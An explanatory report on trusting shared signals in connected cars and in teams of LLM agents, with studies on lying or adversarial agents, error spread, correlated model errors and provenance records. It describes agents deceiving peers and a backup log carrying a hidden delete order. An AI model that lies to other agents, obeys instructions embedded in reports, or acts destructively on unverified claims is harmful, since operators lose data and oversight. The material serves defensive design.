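An agent's message that "Last night's backup is complete" lacks the measurement time, uncertainty and stated field of view that a car's object list includes. The receiver can't tell when the agent looked, which servers it checked, or whether it tried to restore a file.

An agent can't use physical laws to rule out a false report that a backup finished, because a complete backup and a failed one are both physically possible. A report may also contain instructions. A language model receives its orders and its evidence as one stream of text, so a sentence inside a report can change what the agent does next as well as what it believes.

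A lorry blocks the turning car's view, but the software agent doing the deletion can often open the backup itself.

### Whether agents accept a false report

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that an agent typically accepts another agent's flawed output uncritically. Experiments support the narrower claim that agents accept such output mostly when they have little evidence of their own.

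*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) used 120 stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Five agents each saw part of a story and had to work out together where the object ended up. All five agents in a run used the same model, either GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5. Two agents had seen the final position, and in half of the runs one of them lied about it.

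Not counting the agent that lied in some runs, at least three of the other four agents chose the correct location in 72.5 percent of runs when every agent was honest and in 14.2 percent when that agent lied. About half of the failures with a liar ended in a majority for the false location, and the rest ended without agreement on any location. The second witness always reported the truth, and the remaining three agents referred to both reports about equally often. But by the last round, 71 percent of those three agents' statements endorsed the false report and 25 percent endorsed the true one.

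Some of this is reasonable, because in a third of the stories the liar added a move after the real last one, and an honest agent that had left by then couldn't rule it out. Lying also did the most damage in these stories. The models ran with little or no extended reasoning, so they might do better with more.

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, found less deference when agents could answer from their own knowledge. Groups of three discussed questions of fact, common sense and morality, using one of three openly available models. No agent tried to deceive, but some had read a misleading passage. Reading such a passage lowered the accuracy of an agent working alone by 12 to 43 percentage points. When agents in a group disagreed, however, they adopted a misinformed colleague's answer no more often than any other colleague's.

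Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24 to 62 percent of disagreements when it spoke last, but in at most 17 percent when it spoke first. A designer could therefore vary the speaking order, or collect every agent's answer before any of them speaks.

Discussion often added little. When one of three agents was misinformed, discussion was never significantly better than asking the same model three times separately, with the false passage in one prompt, and taking the majority answer. It also used about ten times as many tokens. Discussion helped mainly when most agents had read the false passage, where it scored up to 24 points higher than separate answers and a vote. Operators seldom know in advance whether one agent or most of them will be misinformed.

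### How an error spreads through a group

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for running agent teams by putting an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's standing instructions. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in teams with a reviewer. The first agent could be expected to accept its own instructions, so the more important finding is that the other agents didn't stop the error.

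Repetition helps explain this. Suppose an agent receives messages from *k* colleagues that rely on a false claim, and each message independently leads it to adopt the claim with probability β. The chance that it adopts the claim in that round is

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ.

For groups in which every agent hears every other, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37. An agent that hears the claim from one other agent therefore has a 37 percent chance of adopting it, rising to 75 percent with three agents and 90 percent with five. Agents that had adopted the claim dropped it at a rate of only about 2.5 percent per round. The formula treats each repetition as a new attempt to persuade, although all of them come from one notice, so agents seem to make the same mistake as a car that counts a relayed measurement twice.

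How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In LangGraph, a framework that can route work through a supervising agent, an error that began at the supervisor reached 100 percent of agents, compared with 9.7 percent when it began at a worker. Checking the supervisor's messages should therefore prevent more harm than checking any one worker's. Designers may not need to run every arrangement to find such weak points. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents responded to errors in their input, then used this to rank conditions by how far errors would spread. The predicted rankings correlated with the actual ones at 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the steps in between.

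Removing a dishonest agent doesn't remove its claims. Yan and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5. The other four agents found the right location in 78 percent of runs when the key witness left without reporting anything, but in 31 percent when it made one false report and then left. After revoking an agent's access, an operator therefore also has to find and withdraw the agent's reports and any notes by other agents that rely on them.

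### Reaching agreement with faulty members

Groups of agents can fail to agree even when every member is honest. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on any one of the numbers they had started with. Of 600 runs, 41.6 percent succeeded. The success rate was 67.4 percent with the larger of two Qwen3 models and 15.8 percent with the smaller. Most failures were stalemates rather than wrong choices. Both models are far smaller than the leading ones, so these rates may not apply to leading models.

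Mentioning that some members might be malicious lowered the larger model's success from 75.4 to 59.1 percent, even though none were. Becker and colleagues had better results with a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy under voting by up to 18 points, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. This warning may have worked better because it was about a document rather than about the other agents an agent had to cooperate with. The tasks and models also differed.

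Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested a software filter against disruptive agents in a similar number game. The filter discarded the highest and lowest proposals before each honest agent's model received them. With 15 honest agents and 4 disruptive ones, agreement rose from 30 to 100 percent over ten trials. With no disruptive agents, it also rose, from 60 to 100 percent. But the disruptive agents had proposed extreme numbers, and Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an agent proposing ordinary numbers could evade the filter. The filter also can't be used on written reports, because they have no highest or lowest value to discard.

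Agreement on a number also does not show that the answer is correct. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents solve competition mathematics problems alongside three adversaries that sent wrong answers and claimed complete confidence. When the group relied on senders' stated confidence, the honest majority was right on 10 percent of problems. When each receiver scored the answers itself and could discard those it scored lower than its own, the honest majority was right on 93 percent.

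The four honest agents had solved every problem before they communicated, so they would have done even better by ignoring everyone. Communication was more useful in groups of unequal ability. In one network layout on another mathematics test, with one adversary among seven agents, the weaker honest agents improved from 43 to 60 percent and the stronger ones from 68 to 71 percent.

This defence needs n(1 + 2T) model calls for *n* agents and *T* rounds, so seven agents and six rounds take 91 calls per problem, compared with 7 if each agent answers once. It also works only if the receiver can judge the content. An agent can redo a calculation, but it can't tell whether a backup exists by rereading "Last night's backup is complete".

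### Why many agents are not many witnesses

If ten agents agree that the old database is safe to delete, their agreement may be worth little more than one agent's opinion. Suppose *n* estimates have equally large errors, with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Independent estimates would give σ²/n, so the group is worth

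n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent witnesses. Ten agents at a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8, and adding more can never bring the figure above 1/r, or 2.

| Correlation of errors | 3 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last two rows use measured correlations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 20 models and human raters judged the fit between résumés and jobs, and found a correlation of about 0.65 between the models' departures from the human ratings. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, so three people would typically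 add more independent judgement than a hundred such models.

Multiple-choice tests show the same pattern, though their agreement rates can't be used as *r* in the formula. Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Buying models from several companies therefore helps less than it seems to, and may help even less as models improve.

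Voting can't remove an error that most voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority didn't always choose the correct answer. Asking one model repeatedly may not expose shared errors either. In a small sample of 46 questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave their shared wrong answers with high consistency.

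Shared errors also make one model a poor check on another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

All these studies measured knowledge and judgement rather than observation. Two agents are more independent than the table suggests if they open different backup files, and less independent if they read the same faulty log. An operator should count the separate observations behind a claim before counting the models or people that interpreted them.

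### Recording where a claim came from

To count observations, the operator needs a record of each claim's origin. Xie and colleagues built one that sits between the agents. It works as follows:

1. Software splits each message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from them and sends back claims that contradict them.
3. It labels any other claim as unverified, or checks it against a knowledge base, depending on the setting.
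4. It stores where each claim came from, and which other claims support or contradict it.

The researchers then introduced false claims, some disguised, into three frameworks. The table shows how many tasks produced a usable result without the false claim, and the average number of tokens in those runs.

| Defence | Tasks completed safely | Tokens per safe run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 12,700 |
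| Record, with unverified claims labelled | 88% | 21,200 |
| Record, with extra checks on influential agents | 91% | 30,800 |
| Record, with every unverified claim checked | 93% | 57,600 |
| Guard that screens whole messages | 11% | 19,900 |
| Guard that restricts message routes | 16% | 13,300 |

The two guards kept the false claim out of the final result in more than three quarters of runs, but usually by leaving no usable result. A test that counted only blocked errors would not have recorded these lost results.

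The table's token counts, which are lowest for self-review, leave out failed runs. If failed runs use about as many tokens as successful ones, self-review uses roughly 40,000 tokens per safe result, compared with 24,000 for the record with labels. The record with labels also gets most of the benefit without checking any new claims. Blocking false claims was essential, however. When the software only detected them, 3 percent of runs avoided the error, compared with 2 percent without any defence.

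These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers built the knowledge base themselves and the attacker didn't adapt to the defence. A fresh observation, such as the state of last night's backup, would have no reference to check it against. The deleting agent could still learn from the record that the claim is unverified and that all four messages repeating it come from a single check of one log.

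### Agent identity and current protocols

A record of where each observation came from is useful only if agents can't write entries in each other's names. Signatures and certificates can prevent such forgery, as they do for cars, but they don't verify whether a claim is true in either case.

Current protocols mostly identify services rather than individual claims. Under Agent2Agent, which Google launched in 2025, an agent publishes a card describing its provider, skills and accepted login methods. Version 0.3, released in July 2025, lets the provider sign the card. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, specifies how a tool's server can check an agent's permissions but makes this optional. Neither protocol requires a signature on each claim in its 2025 versions. Once a coordinator has rewritten the backup agent's report, the deleting agent has only the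 coordinator's version.

Signing each original observation and attaching it to every summary would fix this. The signature should identify the operator and the model version as well as the agent. Starting another agent costs almost nothing, so without the operator's name, one operator could present any number of agents as independent witnesses. A receiver needs the model version to judge how similar two agents' errors are likely to be.

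### Separating reports from instructions

Suppose a backup log contains a line that reads like an order to delete other files. An agent that obeys that line does something nobody at the company asked for, even if every fact in the log is correct. Labelling the log as data makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the model still reads the label and the log as one text.

A stronger arrangement uses two agents. The first reads the log and has no tools, so it can't delete anything. It fills in a short form: backup complete (yes, no or cannot tell), time, size, and servers covered. Ordinary software checks the format of each entry, and the agent with permission to delete receives only the form. This prevents instructions hidden in the log from reaching the second agent, although a false "yes" can still get through.

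The form leaves out information that nobody anticipated. If the log also contains a warning that the disk is failing, the form has no field for it. A free-text field would let the order back in, so unexpected remarks should go to a person or to another agent that has no tools.

### Looking again before a costly action

The deleting agent should open the backup and restore a sample file just before it deletes anything. If reports of this kind are wrong 1 percent of the time and the check takes one minute, the check is worthwhile whenever a mistake would take more than 100 minutes to repair, assuming the check catches every wrong report. Losing a customer database far exceeds that threshold, but putting a temporary file in the wrong folder may not.

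An agent checking another agent's observation has to inspect the thing observed. Rereading the first agent's note adds no evidence, and rereading the same log repeats any error in it. If the agent lacks permission to look, or the event is over, it should treat the claim as unverified and choose a reversible action, such as moving an old copy to cheaper storage for a month instead of deleting it.

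Adding agents that only comment is a poor substitute. Yan and colleagues added three observers with no first-hand evidence to the groups with a liar. When the observers joined the discussion, majorities for the false location fell by 90 percent, but majorities for the true one fell too. Having fewer majorities would be useful if the group waits by default, because an uncertain group would leave the database alone, but the observers still couldn't establish whether the backup existed. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, an extra agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote never raised accuracy, probably because it spoke after the others had stated their answers.

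### What a human supervisor should see

An approval request that reads "All agents agree that the old copy is safe to delete" gives a supervisor almost nothing to judge. A more useful request would be, "One agent read the backup log at 02:10. Three others repeated its report. Nobody has restored a file from the backup." This takes a few seconds longer to read, but it shows the supervisor that the backup hasn't been tested.

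The supervisor should also see each agent's answer from before the discussion, because the final vote alone would not show the early doubt or the single report that removed it. In the object-moving stories, more than three quarters of the first answers were "unknown", but discussion with a liar present turned much of that uncertainty into majorities for the false location.

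## Testing the arrangement and planning for lost signals

An assessor of any arrangement that links cars, aircraft or software agents should first ask what would still be safe if every shared signal stopped, arrived late or was wrong. The answer depends mostly on what the receivers use the signals for.

### Adding caution and giving permission

A receiver can be designed so that incoming signals only ever make it more cautious. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car that brakes in two stages. A radio message about an approaching vehicle triggers a partial brake, but only the car's own sensors can trigger the emergency brake. If the radio fails, the car still has its ordinary emergency brake. If a message is false, the car slows down unnecessarily, which is a nuisance and sometimes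 endangers the car behind.

A receiver can also treat a signal as permission to do something it would otherwise avoid. A car might turn across a lane it can't see or follow another car more closely, and a software agent might delete a database because another agent has reported a good backup. In these cases, a wrong signal creates a danger that would not exist without the arrangement.

A signal needs much stronger evidence behind it when it serves as permission to proceed than when it serves only as a warning. In the left-turn example, a hidden car was close enough to matter on 2 percent of turns, and the third car missed 5 percent of those hidden cars. If the turning car creeps forward whenever it gets no warning, a miss leaves it no worse off than it would be without the third car. But a turning car that pulls out whenever the third car reports a clear lane will drive into a hidden car's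 path about once in 1,000 turns.

To reduce that to once in 10 million turns, the third car could miss at most one hidden car in 200,000. After *n* trials without a miss, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*, so proving this would take a test with 600,000 hidden cars and no misses. A few hundred hidden cars would be enough to show whether the third car's warnings are useful as an extra.

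The distinction can disappear in use. A driver who has had good warnings for a year may start to treat the absence of a warning as permission to go. The assessor therefore has to look at how people drive with the system as well as how its designers meant them to use it.

### Following another car by radio

Ordinary adaptive cruise control uses a car's own sensors to measure the distance and speed of the car ahead. The cooperative version also receives the lead car's acceleration by radio, so the following car can start braking at almost the same moment, which allows a shorter gap. According to *Robust model predictive cooperative adaptive cruise control subject to V2V impairments*, the radio signal may determine about 80 percent of the control action.

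If the follower keeps a gap of 0.6 seconds with the radio and needs 1.5 seconds without it, then at 30 m/s (108 km/h) it has to drop back from 18 metres to 45 metres when the link fails. Opening those extra 27 metres takes 13.5 seconds if the follower drives 2 m/s slower than the car ahead, plus a little time to change speed. Until then, the follower has to rely on its own sensing to stay safe at a distance chosen for a car with a working radio.

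If both cars brake equally hard, an 18-metre gap gives the follower 0.6 seconds to detect the braking and apply its own brakes. A fast automated system might manage that. But if the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² and the heavily loaded follower can manage only 5 m/s², the follower needs 90 metres to stop, 15 more than the car ahead. That difference uses up most of the gap and leaves only 0.1 seconds to react, compared with 1 second at the longer gap. A designer should therefore set the length of the shorter gap for the moment just after the link fails, assuming the worst difference in braking that the system allows.

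A long column of cars takes longer to spread out. In a column of ten, nine gaps have to grow by 27 metres each, or 243 metres in total. If jamming cuts every link and the last car drives 2 m/s slower than the first, spreading out takes about two minutes. If each car instead drives 2 m/s slower than the one directly ahead, the last car has to slow to 43 km/h on a motorway.

### Detecting a lost link

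A follower can't treat every missing message as a failure. Suppose the car ahead sends ten messages a second and the channel loses 10 percent of them at random. The follower will miss three in a row about every two minutes, but five in a row only about every three hours. A limit of 0.3 seconds without a message would cause frequent false alarms. A limit of 0.5 seconds would cause few, but the car travels 15 metres in that time. Real losses often come in bursts, for example when a lorry blocks the signal, so designers should measure them on the road before choosing a limit.

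How old information can be also depends on its use. *LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing V2X safety functions, allows information to be up to 0.3 seconds old for a vehicle ahead, 0.5 seconds for vehicles on a crossing path, and 1 second for traffic-light timings.

Once the follower detects a loss, it can fall back in steps. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Connected Autonomous Vehicles by Factoring Communication-Related Constraints* (2018), each car normally receives messages from two cars ahead. If one sender fails, the follower uses the other's acceleration and keeps measuring the car directly ahead with its own sensors. If both fail, it switches to ordinary adaptive cruise control.

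The gap can also grow gradually as the network gets worse. *Adapting Time Headway in Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control to Network Reliability* (Alsuhaim, Rayamajhi and colleagues, 2021) examines this for lost messages, and *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation* (Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues, 2026) examines it for delays. The second paper's controller adds the measured delay to the car's own response time. It first tries to compensate by changing the weight it gives to each car ahead, and widens the gap only if that isn't enough. It then notifies the cars behind, because their settings depend on the gaps in front of them.

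Böhm and colleagues tried this with four vehicles at one-tenth scale. The last two vehicles were each supposed to keep a gap of 0.8 seconds, and the last had a response time of 1.2 seconds. By the paper's formula, the last vehicle could keep that gap only if the radio delay was at most 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 seconds. A delay of 0.6 seconds would require a gap of 1 second. In the experiment, the controller compensated for the first increase in delay without changing the gap, but the last vehicle dropped back after the second.

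The proof shows that each vehicle stays stable even if delays vary quickly, but it covers collision avoidance only once the delay is constant and the gap has settled. Böhm and colleagues leave collision avoidance while the gap is changing to future work, although this is when the follower is too close to rely on its own sensors. They also leave open how a car should distinguish a lasting loss of signal quality from a brief one. A sensible policy would widen the gap quickly but shorten it again only after, say, 30 seconds of good reception, so that an unreliable link doesn't make the car repeatedly speed up and brake.

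*A LiDAR-Driven Fallback Longitudinal Controller for Safer Following in Sudden Braking Scenarios* (2025) reports that some designs consider delays but not complete signal loss. It proposes a fallback controller that runs in parallel with the normal one, which should make the handover quicker because the fallback doesn't have to start up during an emergency.

### What silence means

A lack of warning is evidence of an empty lane only if the sender is working and watching that lane. In the left-turn example, the third car's silence reduces the chance of a hidden car from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent if the third car is known to be doing both. If there is a 10 percent chance that its equipment is off, the figure is about 0.3 percent. If the equipment is certainly off, the chance stays at 2 percent.

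*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* builds this into its trust scores by counting a missing object only if the sender's message has arrived and marks the place as visible. A dishonest sender could still withhold a hazard by marking the place as outside its view, but the receiver would then treat it as unknown instead of clear.

Working equipment can go silent because a standard requires it. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* (2024), the American standard J2945/1 makes a vehicle stop transmitting when it loses its GPS position. The department calls this impractical in dense cities, where tall buildings block satellite signals. Suppliers for its New York trial had to add other ways to locate a vehicle, such as motion sensors and map matching. Stopping is reasonable if the vehicle would otherwise broadcast a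 wrong position, but receivers can't distinguish a silent vehicle from an empty road. A message with a very uncertain position would at least show that a vehicle is nearby.

In the Wyoming trial, trailers blocked the lorries' radio signals until the team moved the antennas to the side mirrors. In the Tampa, Florida, trial, an amateur radio operator's transmissions made the vehicles' radios treat the channel as busy, which slowed data uploads by up to 50 percent.

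Regular status messages reduce the ambiguity. A roadside sensor can report its coverage and any faults, even when it has detected nothing. But a radio may keep sending "working" after the camera's software has frozen. Wu and colleagues call this kind of failure "fresh but wrong". A traffic signal's message, for instance, may have a current time stamp and still show green after the light has turned red. The status message should therefore depend on the detector itself, for example by including the position of a fixed post that the camera should always detect.

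Permissions also need expiry times. Suppose a sensor reports that the oncoming lane is clear for 100 metres, and suppose nobody drives there faster than 20 m/s. A vehicle just beyond that stretch could reach the junction in 5 seconds. If the turn takes 3 seconds, the turning car has to start within 2 seconds of the measurement. Warnings should last longer, because a hazard may remain after the last message about it. When a warning expires, the receiver should treat the place as unknown.

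Operators can announce planned outages so that cars don't take silence from a camera switched off for maintenance to mean the road is clear. The announcement has to reach cars before the outage begins or through another channel. Cars that miss it still need the status messages and expiry times to avoid that mistake.

### Data that takes too long to process

A message can arrive promptly and still delay the receiver. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2026) shows that one malicious sender can do this to cars that share features. Without an attack, four perception systems took an average of 0.04 to 0.05 seconds per frame on the test car's graphics card. With the malicious data, they took 1 to 4.1 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 57 metres in 4.1 seconds.

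The results varied with the software and hardware. The paper counts an attack as successful if it causes a delay of more than 1.5 seconds. On the test car's card, three of the systems exceeded that limit in at least 97 percent of frames and the fourth in 15 percent. On a much faster card, one system exceeded it in almost every frame, but the other three exceeded it in about 1 percent of frames or fewer. The attacker also needed full knowledge of the receiver's software.

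ROBOSAC, the defence that repeats the detection with different groups of senders, restored much of the detection accuracy but made the delay about nine times worse, because each repetition was already slow. It would have passed a test that measured only accuracy.

A faster processor helps, but a deadline protects the car more reliably. The car can run its own perception separately and discard the shared result if it isn't ready in 0.2 seconds. It then loses information about places hidden from its sensors, as it would if somebody jammed the radio, but it can still respond to what those sensors detect. The two processes need separate computing capacity because the malicious data could otherwise slow both.

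### A test programme

No single test covers both rare faults and ordinary driving, so an assessor needs several kinds.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Component error rates | How often a detector or radio fails in known conditions | Whether a failure would cause a collision |
| Injected faults | Whether the receiver notices a fault and falls back | How often the fault will happen on the road |
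| Adversarial tests | That a particular attack works | That no other attack would |
| Closed-loop simulation | Whether an error changes the driving enough to cause a collision | The effect of anything missing from the simulator |
| Track trials | Whether real radios, sensors and brakes work together | Rare failures or the behaviour of a large fleet |
| Field trials | How people and equipment behave in ordinary traffic | Effects on rare crashes, unless the trial is very large |

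USDOT's *A Cybersecurity-Enhanced Connected and Automated Vehicle System* (2026) describes a component test in which shared perception lost 80 percent of its data packets. The new method performed up to 7.5 percent better than its competitors. This result helps a designer choose between methods, but an average over all vehicles doesn't show whether the method missed the vehicle in the turning car's path.

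Component tests can also cover conditions that don't yet exist on the road. *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (2026) simulated radio messages between more than 100,000 vehicles whose movements came from real traffic recordings. Such a simulation can show how the radio channel would perform if every vehicle were connected, but not how drivers would respond to the messages.

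An injected fault has to be strong enough to trigger the receiver's fallback. Suppose a car sends a message every 0.1 seconds, each message normally takes 0.05 seconds to arrive, and the receiver accepts information up to 0.3 seconds old. Dropping two messages guarantees an age of only 2 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25 seconds, so the receiver may never need its fallback, and the assessor learns very little about the fallback if the car passes. Dropping three guarantees 0.35 seconds, which is above the limit.

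A collision after an injected fault may have had another cause, so Wu and colleagues run two copies of the same simulated car. One acts on the faulty messages and the other on the true state of the traffic. The second copy has no physical presence in the simulation, so it can't affect other vehicles. The test counts a communication failure only if the first copy breaks the safety rule and the second doesn't. If both break it, the traffic was dangerous anyway. In 100 scenes without injected faults, the method reported no communication failures.

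The framework then gradually weakens each fault that caused a failure until weakening it further would prevent the failure. This gives the designer a rough safety margin. For instance, if a two-second delay causes a collision but a one-second delay doesn't, the fallback has to act somewhere in between.

The same framework tested a brake warning that one car relays to another. There were no collisions in 10 runs with the relay, 7 in 10 without it, and 9 in 10 when the middle car had no radio. The difference between 7 and 9 could easily be chance, but the benefit of a working relay is clear in this simulation. That benefit would disappear whenever the middle car in a real queue lacked the equipment.

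Closed-loop simulation lets a false report affect the driving, which changes what happens next. In a simulated left turn in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, continuously removing an oncoming vehicle from the receiving car's list of obstacles caused a collision. A test of detection rates alone would have recorded only one missing object. Adversarial tests should also run in closed loop, and the attackers should know the defence, because detection rates fall when attackers adapt.

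Simulations can also replay real crashes. Zimmermann and colleagues used cases from a German crash database and found that V2X braking added a large benefit over braking with visual sensors alone. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) tested a similar two-stage brake in 35 scenarios with cars and bicycles, and estimated injury severity so a slower collision could count as a partial success. But a crash database contains no journeys that ended safely, so replaying its cases can't show how often a false message would make the car brake on an ordinary day.

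Track trials can reveal incompatible equipment before the public encounters it. In June 2018, the teams behind the American pilots made 102 test runs with six vehicles and radio units from five suppliers, and USDOT reports that messages passed successfully between them. Even 102 runs without a failure would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate was below about 3 percent. A fleet also needs load tests, because a track trial with a few cars couldn't have revealed the queue of questions that built up during the San Francisco power failure.

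### Evidence from New York's streets

The strongest field evidence on V2X here comes from New York City, which equipped 3,000 city vehicles and 470 roadside units. USDOT's *NYC Connected Vehicle Pilot Found That 83 Percent of Participants Felt Safer* (2022) reports that the vehicles recorded 189,374 events between January and November 2021. The evaluation compared drivers before and after the warnings began. Because many drivers slow down without being told, it also used a control group whose equipment recorded when it would have given a warning, without giving one.

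Across 40,635 speeding events, drivers slowed to the limit 47 more times per 1,000 events when they heard the warning. After a red-light warning, they braked about 0.137 m/s² harder on average, which over 3 seconds would reduce their speed by only about 1.5 km/h more. That average could combine a few drivers who stopped with many who ignored the warning. Warnings about crossing vehicles also reduced the estimated risk of conflict.

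USDOT reports larger headline figures, with red-light running down by 41 percent and unsafe lane changes down by 46 percent, but these measure risky driving rather than crashes. Another headline figure, an 8.75 mph drop in speed on curves, comes from only 27 events. The findings on pedestrian warnings come from simulation rather than observed crashes.

Wyoming's pilot shows why the silent control group was useful. Drivers there slowed down within 3 seconds of 85 percent of forward collision warnings. That figure is much larger than the extra 47 in 1,000, but it doesn't separate drivers who responded to the warning from those who would have braked anyway because the car ahead was getting closer.

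In surveys of New York drivers, 38 percent said the alerts helped them drive more safely, but about 46 percent were concerned about too many alerts and about 40 percent about false ones. The pandemic changed the city's travel patterns, according to an independent assessment for USDOT. The control group should remove some of that effect, but the results may still differ in normal traffic.

None of these summaries reports a measured fall in crashes. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles was probably too small to show one from vehicle-to-vehicle warnings. Suppose those vehicles had 200 crashes a year with other vehicles, and 1 percent of the other vehicles had radios. The radios could then help in about 2 of those crashes. Even if they prevented half of them, there would be only one fewer crash a year, far less than the normal variation.

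### How many vehicles can take part

If 20 percent of vehicles have radios, only about 4 percent of random pairs can exchange messages. Signals from roadside equipment can reach the full 20 percent. The figure for object lists falls in between, because the hidden vehicle doesn't need a radio. The last column assumes that four other cars can see the hazard and that each is equally likely to have a radio.

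| Vehicles equipped | Both vehicles in a random pair | Receiver with a working roadside unit | Receiver and at least one of four observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 47% |
| 90% | 81% | 90% | 90% |

The 4 percent figure is based on random encounters. City vehicles that work in the same streets meet each other more often than that, while an equipped car in a rural area may never meet another. Messages may also fail to arrive, so the table gives only the share of encounters in which help is possible.

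Low participation makes even a good system hard to evaluate. If V2X prevents half of the crashes between equipped vehicles and 20 percent of vehicles have it, total crashes between vehicles fall by 2 percent. Distinguishing that fall from chance by comparing two periods would require about 19,000 crashes in each. A more efficient evaluation would record whether both vehicles in each crash had working radios and compare those crashes with similar ones in which the radios were present but the warnings were silent.
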